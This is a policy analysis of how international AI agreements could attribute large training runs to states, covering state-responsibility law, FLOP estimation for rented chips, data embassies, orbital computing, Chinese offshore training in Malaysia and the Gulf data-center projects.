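A state is responsible for what its own organs do (Article 4) and for bodies its law empowers to exercise governmental authority (Article 5). It is also responsible for people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8), and for conduct it acknowledges and adopts as its own (Article 11). Otherwise private conduct isn't the state's act, even if the state could have regulated it. A military agency that ordered a company to carry out a training run would probably make the run its state's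 act. A subsidy or an export license for chips would not be enough. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that American funding, training and equipment did not by themselves make the Contra rebels' abuses American acts. For that, the United States would have needed effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred.

None of the facts given about the example run meets these tests, so in law it is nobody's act but the companies'.

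A state may still be at fault for failing to prevent what private people do. In 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice held that the initial attack was not Iran's act, but that Iran had breached its own duty to protect the embassy. The occupation became Iran's act later, when Iran's leaders endorsed it and decided to continue it. Such duties usually require due diligence, which means taking reasonable measures with the means available. A state that takes such measures has met its obligation even if the harm occurs.

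Due diligence can also apply across borders. In 2007 the Court found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica in Bosnia, though it had not committed the genocide itself. How much a state had to do depended largely on its capacity to influence the people involved. An AI treaty with a similar duty could bind both A, through the parent company, and C, through the data center.

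Due diligence is a standard for judging a government's effort, so it cannot determine whose allowance 2×10^26 FLOP counts against. It also applies only where a state already has an obligation, and no general rule of international law forbids training a large model. A pledge therefore has to create its own attribution rule, which Article 55 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility allows.

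Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states internationally responsible for "national activities" in space, including those of private companies, and requires the "appropriate" state to authorize and supervise the companies. But the treaty defines neither term, so lawyers still argue about which state is the appropriate one when a company from one country launches from another. AI negotiators could word a state's duty the same way, provided that they also define both terms.

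### Matching the duty to a point of control

As the argument from jurisdictional control implies, the best state to hold responsible depends on what the pledge requires.

Enforcing a cap on training requires someone who can stop the run before it finishes. The developer can do this, and so can the operator, by cutting off the machines. If neither does, only C and D can send officials into the data centers, which is a reason to give them the job of enforcement. But they may not know the size of the whole run. D's share is below the threshold, so D may need the developer or A to tell it that the rest of the run is in C.

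The developer's home state is the natural choice for a testing duty, because the developer is normally the one who can hold back release. GCSP reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to frontier models before release. C has much less power at this stage, because the developer can copy the weights abroad and release the model from there. F can make testing a condition of sale, as the European Union can under its AI Act, but it cannot prevent release in other countries. If the developer publishes the weights, F may not be able to keep the model out either.

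Incident reporting needs someone who sees what the model does in use. A developer that runs the model for its customers can see much of this. When other companies run downloaded weights, the developer may see nothing, and those companies or their customers are better placed to report. This favors giving the duty to the states where people use the model.

Some incidents happen before any customer is involved, though. GCSP suggests defining incidents to include theft of weights, loss of control and harmful cyberattacks, and allowing about 72 hours to report them. The developer or operator would notice a theft first, so an incident pledge should bind the home and host states too, even if that produces some duplicate reports.

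An agreement with all three duties may need to make a different state responsible for each. If it uses a single phrase such as "any entity within its jurisdiction" for all three, the parties have to work out which state is responsible for each duty after a training run has started.

### The US-China talks

The United States and China have not published a commitment detailed enough to raise these questions of wording. At their Washington summit in September 2026, they agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling these "SI incidents" and the Chinese government calling them "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump said after the summit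 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Expectations for the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, were somewhat more concrete. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described a planned dialogue in which the two governments would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. On 20 November, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails". According to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not say what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

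Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included that understanding. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

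The alert channel comes closest of these to a duty that would need an attribution rule. If an American company's model caused an incident while running in a third country, the September wording would leave it unclear whether the United States had to send an alert.

American policy on data centers is more specific about companies, using their nationality to decide what may happen on another state's territory. WGCU reports that Trump also said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad. If he carried this out, the territorial and nationality rules would more often give the same result for American developers, though not when they rented foreign machines. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi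 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

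## Counting training runs by territory

Under the territorial rule, a host state has to find the training runs on its soil and estimate how large they are. A government could do this in four steps:

1. List the data centers with enough AI chips to matter.
2. Find out who uses the chips in each one, and for how long.
3. Estimate the FLOP of each large job.
4. Compare the estimate with the threshold in the agreement.

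### The calculation

The third step is a multiplication:

FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Nvidia's B200, a chip now used for training, has a published peak of about 2.25×10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common training format. Suppose the developer in the example run rents 20,000 B200s in C for 77 days (6.65 million seconds) and achieves 40% utilization, roughly what developers have reported for large runs.

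20,000 × 2.25×10^15 × 0.4 × 6.65×10^6 ≈ 1.2×10^26 FLOP

C's share of the run is 1.2×10^26 FLOP. About 13,300 of the same chips in D over the same period would account for the other 0.8×10^26. If each state tests only its own share against the threshold of 10^26, C reports its share and D reports nothing, so the published record shows the run at 60% of its true size.

Utilization is the least reliable number in the calculation, because a government can't observe it from outside. If C assumed 30%, its estimate would fall to 0.9×10^26 and C would report nothing either. If D assumed 50%, its estimate would reach the threshold. An agreement could avoid this by setting a default utilization for every host and letting developers correct it from their logs. The default should probably be on the high side, since an unnecessary report does less harm than a missing one.

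The peak speed can also mislead. Nvidia advertises a figure twice as high for the B200, but it assumes that the chip can skip half the calculations because they involve zeros, which is seldom true in training. However, a developer can double the chip's speed by training with 8-bit numbers, so the host needs to know the number format as well as the chip model.

A developer can check the result against an estimate based on the number of weights and the amount of training data. A common approximation is six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with a trillion weights, all of them active, trained on 33 trillion tokens, would take about 2×10^26 FLOP. This estimate covers the whole run, even if it took place in several countries.

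About 3,500 B200 chips would need a full year to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a host state could start with sites of that size, but it couldn't safely ignore smaller ones. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many data centers with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that rules must cover small sites too.

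### What the host can see

| What the host needs to know | Can it tell unaided? | Who knows? |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centers are | Yes, from construction and grid connections | Operator |
| How many chips they hold | Roughly, from imports and power use | Operator |
| Whether a job is training | Sometimes, from the pattern of power use | Developer, perhaps operator |
| How many FLOP the run takes | No | Developer |
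| Who the final customer is | No | Operator, unless its tenant resells the capacity |
| Whether part of the run is abroad | No | Developer |

Large sites are hard to hide because the electricity company would know about them. A server with eight B200 chips draws up to about 14 kilowatts, so C's 20,000 chips would need up to about 36 megawatts before cooling.

Power use is much weaker evidence of what the chips are doing. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) quotes a description of training as long, intensive computation with a fairly predictable power draw, usually in dedicated facilities. Eleven weeks of steady demand would fit that description, but it could also come from a busy service running finished models around the clock.

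Harack and colleagues say that foreign governments can observe a state's investments in computing and power, but can't reliably learn the details of its computations. The host state's advantage is mostly legal, because it can order the operator to hand over records. It would need to use this power, because when Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed ten experts for *Compute North vs. Compute South*, including three from large cloud companies, none was willing or able to say how many chips the companies had in each place. Norway already requires data center operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

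According to *Beyond Training* (2026), cloud companies already let customers run finished models only in chosen regions and keep the audit logs there. A host state could require operators to keep similar local records of training jobs, but a log of who rented which machines would not show how many FLOP a run used.

### The Oxford census

A host state can build its own list from permits and customs records. Outsiders have to rely on what companies publish, and researchers at Oxford have made the best-known attempt to build a list that way.

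For the first version, Lehdonvirta and colleagues checked the websites and customer interfaces of six cloud companies in October 2023. They listed every cloud region (a cluster of connected data centers in one area) and noted which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent there. They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Customers could rent at least one of the chips in 101 of those regions, in 30 countries.

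*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, later extended the method to nine companies that together hold about 70% of the global market: three from the United States (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three from China (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three from Europe (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). According to ITPro, 132 of the 225 regions in the study had AI accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run models. From those regions, the study counted 33 countries with AI hardware and 24 with hardware suited to training.

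The census recorded which types of chip a region offered, not how many, so some of the 24 countries may have far too few to host the example run. Other countries may be able to host it, because the census left out smaller cloud companies, government supercomputers and private clusters, which companies build mainly for themselves. Meta trained its Llama and Llama 2 models on such clusters. The first version of the census also left out Google's own AI chips.

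Finland, which backed the Paris declaration, is an example of this effect. In the 2023 data it has one cloud region and none of the listed chips, yet the LUMI supercomputer, in the Finnish town of Kajaani, has 11,912 AI-capable chips from AMD, a competitor of Nvidia. A government that relied on the census alone might conclude that it had nothing to count. Bahrain and Norway, which also backed the declaration, had no listed chips in their cloud regions either.

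The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, now collects similar data automatically, as its *AI compute* explains. It divides regions into smaller zones and grades each zone by the best chip on offer. A zone with a few A100s, which date from 2020, therefore gets the same top grade as one with thousands of B200s. The OECD hopes to add estimates of energy use and data center capacity, which would be more useful for a FLOP threshold. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) covers more kinds of site in a table that lists supercomputers, private clusters and cloud regions by country. The table is closer to the list a host would need, but it doesn't identify training runs.

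### Arguments for and against the rule

The main advantage of the territorial rule is that borders are mostly clear and a chip can be in only one country at a time. If each host country counts only the share of a training run that takes place on its territory, countries can't count the same computation twice.

The host state can also act on the training runs it counts, by sending inspectors or cutting the power. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call territorial jurisdiction the most enforceable kind and point out that every state has it, including small ones. A host could require an audit of the algorithms and training data before a run begins. The researchers think this could give some influence to countries with neither leading developers nor a large market, provided the machines are on their territory.

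Developers can often avoid a strict host by training elsewhere. Distance from the server matters less for training than for a voice assistant, because no user is waiting for a response. The experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed said that developers elsewhere could usually send their training to the United States without much loss of performance. A developer can also save a partly trained model and finish the run in another country. Laws that keep certain data at home and export controls on chips limit these moves, but neither is meant to make runs easier to count.

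Staffing may also be an obstacle. A small country with one large, foreign-run data center would need engineers who can read training logs and recognize when an operator's figures are inconsistent. AI companies want the same people and can generally pay them more. An international inspectorate could lend the country experts, but only if the country agreed to let them in.

Even a well-staffed host may never see the model, since the developer can copy the weights abroad as soon as training ends. C would then know that a large run had taken place but not what it produced, so the rule is a poor fit for a pledge to test models.

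### Data embassies

A data embassy is a facility in one country that holds data under another country's law. After cyberattacks in 2007, Estonia wanted a safe copy of its state records abroad, and in 2017 it agreed with Luxembourg to keep one there. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. Mondaq's *Data Embassies* explains that the host can't compel access to the servers or the data just because they are on its territory.

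Saudi Arabia has proposed extending this idea to companies. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025, with three types of hub:

- A Private Hub is a data center that a foreign government runs, with sovereign immunity, as Bird & Bird's *KSA* (2025) describes it.
- An Extended Hub belongs to an authorized company, which serves itself or others under the foreign state's law, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025).
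- In a Virtual Hub, a local company runs the servers, but foreign law still applies to what customers keep on them.

CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* notes that a hub can be a whole data center or an isolated part of one. Foreign and Saudi law could therefore apply in the same building.

Saudi Arabia had not enacted the draft as of May 2026, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, and there was no sign by November that it had. The plan may well involve training as well as storage. Computer Weekly reported that analysts thought the law would help Saudi Arabia obtain the restricted American chips that it and foreign companies would need to build AI systems there. Nvidia had just announced a deal to ship 18,000 chips to the country's sovereign wealth fund. If each chip performed about as well as a B200, together they could reach 10^26 FLOP in about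 ten weeks.

The two Emirati plans are less definite, and neither is a working arrangement for training models under foreign law. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) reported in January that G42, an AI group based in Abu Dhabi, wanted foreign governments to keep data in its facilities under their own laws. The same month, the leaders of India and the United Arab Emirates told their officials to explore digital embassies in each other's countries. According to the Indian newspaper Vartha Bharati, India's foreign secretary said that these would hold only data of national importance and would first need a clear regulatory framework.

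Such an arrangement would apply the territorial rule where the host lacks the power that justifies it. An ordinary embassy is still on the host's territory, although the host's police may not enter without permission, and the same is presumably true of a data embassy. If Saudi Arabia pledged to report every run "on its territory", it would have to report runs in hubs that it had promised not to inspect. If the pledge covered runs "under its jurisdiction", Saudi Arabia could attribute a run in a hub to the foreign state, while the foreign state could attribute it to Saudi Arabia because the building was there.

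A drafter could close this gap by counting the run as the host's unless the foreign state is also a party and has accepted the run in writing. The agreement should also bar hosts from granting any immunity that would block inspections under the agreement. Otherwise, C could turn its data center into a hub under the law of a state outside the agreement, and no party could inspect 60% of the example run.

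Putting a data center under foreign law doesn't change its physical location, either. Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* notes that drones struck Amazon data centers in West Asia in March 2026, and warns that data embassies may present dependence on foreign infrastructure as sovereignty.

### Computing in orbit

Companies have proposed putting data centers in orbit, where sunlight is almost constant. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming territory in space, so a state's pledge that covered only training runs "on its territory" would not apply to a run on a satellite.

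As a substitute, Article VIII provides that the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. The Registration Convention of 1975 requires that state to be a launching state, one that launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If several states qualify, they must agree on which one registers it. If a company in A buys a satellite and launches it from C, either state could therefore register it, but only one should.

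Registration is a poor substitute for territory in other ways. A state's entry in the UN register describes the satellite's orbit and general function, but doesn't have to mention chips. Inspectors can't easily reach the satellite, though the state of registry might order a ground station in its own country to shut it down. If the satellite is sold in orbit, the buyer's home state can't take over the registration unless it was one of the launching states.

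For now, running C's 20,000 chips in orbit would take roughly ten hectares of solar panels, which would be hard to hide. But a developer would more likely spread the chips over many satellites, perhaps on several registries, and each state's share might then fall below the threshold. An agreement that uses the territorial rule should therefore cover computing "on a state's territory or on space objects on its registry" and apply the threshold to the whole run.

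## Rented and offshore computing power in Southeast Asia and the Gulf

The largest training runs on a host state's territory may belong to foreign companies. In Southeast Asia, Chinese developers rent advanced Nvidia chips that American export controls keep them from buying for use in China. In the Gulf, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building large sites with American partners, but most of the capacity they have announced does not exist yet.

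### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

By November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, reprinted from the Financial Times. The article relies on two unnamed people with direct knowledge, who said offshore training had risen steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. The two companies did not respond to requests for comment, and the article doesn't name a site or give the size of any training run. It is reasonable evidence that Chinese companies trained models abroad, but it doesn't show whether any run reached 10^26 FLOP.

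In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers from a Chinese company had carried training data to Malaysia on hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there, and they planned to take the finished model back to China. If each server held eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would have taken more than three years, so an agreement that covered only training runs above that threshold would not cover this case.

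In March 2026, the newspaper reported a much larger plan, under which ByteDance would use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. At 40% utilization, that many chips could complete the example run in about ten weeks. But this was a plan, and the number of chips doesn't show how ByteDance would divide them between training models and running them.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that everyone in China would have less advanced computing power, "no matter when you actually started leasing or building capacities outside of China". He expected the change to affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models, Hürriyet Daily News reported. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, DayOne runs the two largest data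 center sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from a single unnamed technology company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance.

Analysis of the models themselves is less conclusive. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had found that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. The United States bars exports of these chips to China. Even if DePue is right, the developers could have rented chips abroad or used smuggled chips in China, so his finding doesn't identify the host state. The Financial Times' sources had said a year earlier that DeepSeek trained its models in China.

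### Who could know about a run, and who could stop it

In the usual arrangement, a Chinese company leases a data center that a non-Chinese company owns and operates. An intermediary may also own the chips, rent space for them in someone else's building and sell computing time to the developer. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* said companies providing only the building may know little about who ultimately uses the chips.

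The table follows a Chinese company's training run on American chips in Malaysia.

| Step | Which state is best placed to know? | Which state could act? |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company buys the chips and ships them to Malaysia | United States, through the seller | United States, by refusing an export license |
| The cloud company installs them in a data center | Malaysia | Malaysia, by inspecting the site or cutting its power |
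| The developer rents the machines | The cloud company's home state, if it asks | That state, or the United States through its chip rules |
| Engineers send in the data and start the run | China, if it asks | China, through the developer, or Malaysia, by shutting down the machines |
| The developer copies the weights | China, if it asks | China, until the developer publishes them |

The United States has used its influence over chip rentals as well as sales. Oracle, an American company, canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November 2026 after American officials expressed concerns, according to ChinaTalk. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services, according to the Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Nvidia, also an American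 company, therefore has some of the information that a host would need.

Chinese companies have also tried to own the machines they use abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them. If the department had approved them, the developer and the operator would have had the same home state, and China could have ordered one company to report both the training run and the machines.

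China bars its companies from sending private data abroad, which already gives it control over part of the process. The Financial Times' sources said that a developer customizing a model with a Chinese client's data therefore has to train it in China. Engineers are easier to move than the data, and they can sometimes direct a run on rented machines remotely.

Malaysia has little control over the weights of models trained there. Its export permits for American AI chips don't apply to copies of models trained on those chips, and Alibaba lets anyone download its Qwen models.

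### How much of China's computing power is abroad

The most widely quoted estimate comes from a study released in October 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. News reports usually give its result as a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, included the underlying numbers in its summary of the South China Morning Post's coverage. They are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match the combined peak speed of a mix of chips.

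The study added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and remote access through foreign cloud companies. It estimated that remote access would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million in 2027, while China's total would grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million. Remote access would therefore rise from 22% to 32% of the total. These accounts of the study give no error range, although smuggling and private leases must be hard to measure. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that the institute attributed a further fifth of China's supply to smuggling.

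Two other sets of estimates show the uncertainty. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, estimated China's total computing power at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million, and cited remote access as one of the main reasons for the wide range. By November, ChinaTalk had a new model with a lower share for remote access. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put the rented amount between 670,000 and about 9 million, probably near the low end.

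| Estimate | Rented abroad (million H100-equivalents) | China's total (million) | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | More than 0.9 (implied) | 2.8 | More than a third |
| King, May 2026 | 0.67 to about 9 | Not compared | Not compared |
| Institute for Progress, for 2026 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 22% |
| Institute for Progress, for 2027 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 32% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 | About 6 (implied) | About a fifth |

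The implied figures, calculated from the published shares, suggest that the estimates for 2026 mostly agree on the rented amount, at around a million H100-equivalents, and disagree mainly about China's total. ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share fell from more than a third to about a fifth, even though its estimate of the rented amount probably rose.

For large training runs, total computing power matters less than the number of chips in big clusters. When ChinaTalk counted only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which China could use to train its most advanced models, the rented share of computing power rose to about a third. This share measures capacity rather than actual use for training, since developers can also use these clusters to run finished models.

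Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that, at the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. Because this measure goes by ownership, a Singaporean company's chips in Johor wouldn't count as Chinese even if ByteDance rented all of them. A government needs to include chips rented abroad when estimating what Chinese developers can train, but not when estimating how much computing power is in China.

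Three data centers in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the known overseas computing power at sites linked to Chinese tenants, according to ChinaTalk's analysis of Epoch's data. Most of the rest is at a site run by Oracle on the Indonesian island of Batam. Together, tracked sites in the two places added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. If a single developer could use all of that new capacity at 40% utilization, it could complete the example run in little more than a week. A territorial agreement that included China but not Malaysia would therefore miss much of China's offshore training.

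The forecast for 2027 now looks too high because it predates the US rule of 19 November 2026, which requires licenses for data centers abroad that rent more than a small amount of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk estimates that each additional ten percentage points of rented capacity the rule stops will put the computing power available for China's most advanced models a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. How much the rule will stop is uncertain, because American officials will review applications case by case and have published no criteria. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that some existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

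The restrictions are showing early signs of an effect. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, had expected to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but was behind schedule, and a source told Reuters that the restrictions could delay it until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to overseas computing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, a Tom's Hardware article, cites a Bloomberg report of spare computing capacity in the region.

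Some of the demand may move instead of disappearing. A consultant quoted in Hindustan Times thought middlemen might lease capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan. ChinaTalk notes that the rule doesn't yet cover data centers in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects officials to clarify this. DeepSeek plans to train its next generation of models mainly on Huawei chips. Each of these choices would change which state the training run is attributed to under the territorial rule.

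### What Malaysia and Singapore can see

A territorial rule would give Malaysia most of the work, but its government has not been collecting the information it would need. Companies don't need a license to import AI chips, and data centers don't have to disclose their users. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. In November 2026, operators had still not given the trade ministry any details about their customers in China, and many had signed confidentiality agreements that would make it harder to volunteer them.

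Until recently, Malaysia's main chip rule concerned exports. Since July 2025, American AI chips have needed a permit to leave the country. This helps stop smuggling, but a foreign developer can train a model on chips that stay in Malaysia. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani acknowledged a similar limit when asked about the local unit of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of helping divert Nvidia chips to China. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that he could not see which law to use to investigate the company if it bought chips for its own data centers. Megaspeed denies the allegations.

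Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their electricity use and the number of chips they import. It expects to bring a wider data center bill to parliament in 2027. However, Johari has said that the chip disclosures will cover only chips subject to US export controls. They would omit other chips, even those that could perform just as many operations. Before joining an AI agreement, Malaysia would need to register chips by their performance, regardless of who made them.

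Both governments also depend on information from abroad. Johari wants the United States to vet buyers and tell Malaysia which companies intend to bring in chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Singapore's authorities complained that their American counterparts had given them "limited information or assistance" during a 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. In a separate case that February, Singapore's prosecutors used its fraud law to charge three men with misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Prosecutors can use that law against a company that lies about its customer, but it doesn't create a record of training by truthful customers.

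Malaysia can act quickly once it knows which companies to act against. After the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist on 24 November, Malaysia's trade ministry had operators told not to host them, lease them space or provide them services, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*. An AI agreement could use the same method to stop a training run if somebody reported it in time.

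Investment gives Malaysia reason both to cooperate with Washington and to keep its Chinese customers. Data center and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion, or 35.2%, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was the largest foreign investor across all sectors, with about RM60 billion, while China and Singapore each contributed around RM38 billion. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports a worst-case estimate from the Malaysian bank CIMB that the restrictions could reduce 2027 economic growth by 0.19 percentage points.

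Malaysia's government has chosen to comply. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* quotes Johari saying that the rules would give investors "clear direction". Other governments may be less willing to accept American control over what happens in their data centers. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that foreign governments have resisted a bill in Congress that would widen US powers over remote access. If host countries would more readily accept similar duties under an agreement they had helped to write, that would be a reason to include them in the negotiations from the start.

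### The Gulf sites

The UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi is supposed to reach 5 gigawatts. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati group G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Everything beyond that phase is still only planned (The National, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

The first 200 megawatts of the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi were due in 2026. In May, the Emirati ambassador to the United States said the first advanced chips had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). In August, an executive at Khazna, the data center company working on the site, told Khaleej Times that workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and were installing equipment inside. He still expected to hand over capacity to customers that year (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW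 UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). In June, Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) had reported a first phase of 500 megawatts, so officials may have been counting different things. In late October, The National still described progress as unclear, and none of these reports confirms that customers were using the site.

Even 200 megawatts would matter for a territorial pledge. If a fifth of the power went to cooling and other equipment, the rest could supply about 90,000 B200 chips, enough to finish the example run in roughly four weeks. For comparison, all data centers in the UAE used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of around 340 megawatts.

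It is less clear whether the site will train models. The ambassador said that it could "serve roughly half the world's population", which sounds more like running models for users. The war with Iran may also favor that use. Six months after the March strikes on Amazon's data centers, Reuters reported that the government was reworking the campus into a network of smaller sites. Large training runs work best with the chips close together, while a service for users is easier to divide among sites. But if the chips suit both uses, the tenants can switch between them, so an inspector would need to keep checking.

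The partners in Stargate UAE said in 2025 that G42, an Emirati company, would build it and that two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, would operate it. If OpenAI trained a model there, the territorial rule would attribute the training run to the UAE, while the nationality rule would attribute it to the United States.

The Emirates also develops its own models, including Jais and K2 Think, which its AI minister mentions in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026). A country's models need not be trained on its own territory. G42 trained the first version of Jais in California in 2023, on a supercomputer it had built with the American chip company Cerebras. That run was far below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but a run above it under the same arrangement would count as American by territory and Emirati by company nationality.

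Saudi Arabia's plans are at an earlier stage. Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, aims for more than 6 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2034. Humain and Nvidia announced the latest addition, a planned 84-megawatt project, in October 2026, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity for the Gulf* (2026). That is 1.4% of the target, but on the assumptions used for Abu Dhabi it could power almost 40,000 B200s, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. The article doesn't specify who would use the chips or whether they would train models with them.

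### Trump's threat against building abroad

On 20 November, President Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad, but this had not become formal policy by the end of the month. He threatened a "tremendous tax" on companies that built abroad and admitted he had not discussed the idea with his officials, according to TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*. ČT24's *Trump chce udržet datová centra v USA, firmám hrozí obřími daněmi*, a Czech report, notes that the US Constitution gives Congress the power to set federal taxes, so it is unclear how he would impose one.

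Trump singled out Google's plan to invest $15 billion in AI infrastructure in Finland. Meta and Anthropic have plans in Canada. Finland and Canada both backed the Paris declaration. Under the territorial rule, fewer training runs by American companies would be attributed to these two countries if the companies trained their models in the United States.

The effect on the Gulf is harder to predict. The National suggests that the threat could encourage Saudi Arabia and the UAE to develop more of their own AI. A ban on building, read literally, might not stop American developers from training there, because G42 is doing the building in Abu Dhabi and OpenAI could remain as an operator or tenant.

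## Training runs spread over several countries

The example run already takes place in two countries, C and D, and a developer could divide it among more. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In distributed training, one organization coordinates a run across distant sites, usually large data centers. In decentralized training, a community contributes the machines and nobody coordinates the run centrally. The runs that have pooled machines over the internet so far fall between the two, because a company organized each of them.

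### How sites can train apart

Developers usually speed up training by giving each of many groups of chips its own copy of the model. Each group processes its own part of a batch of data and works out a gradient, the small change to every weight that would improve the model's predictions. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same change before starting the next batch. Without this exchange, the copies' weights would diverge.

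A gradient contains one number for each weight, so the exchanges are very large. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, trained in about 235,000 updates. Over a typical home connection, each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, avoids most of these exchanges. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a cycle with four steps:

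1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone on its own data for several hundred steps.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved.
4. The sites average these changes, use the average to update the shared weights, and start again.

With k sites, the average is:

average change = (1/k) × sum over all sites of (starting weights − site's new weights)

The method treats this average as if it were a gradient and adds some momentum from earlier rounds.

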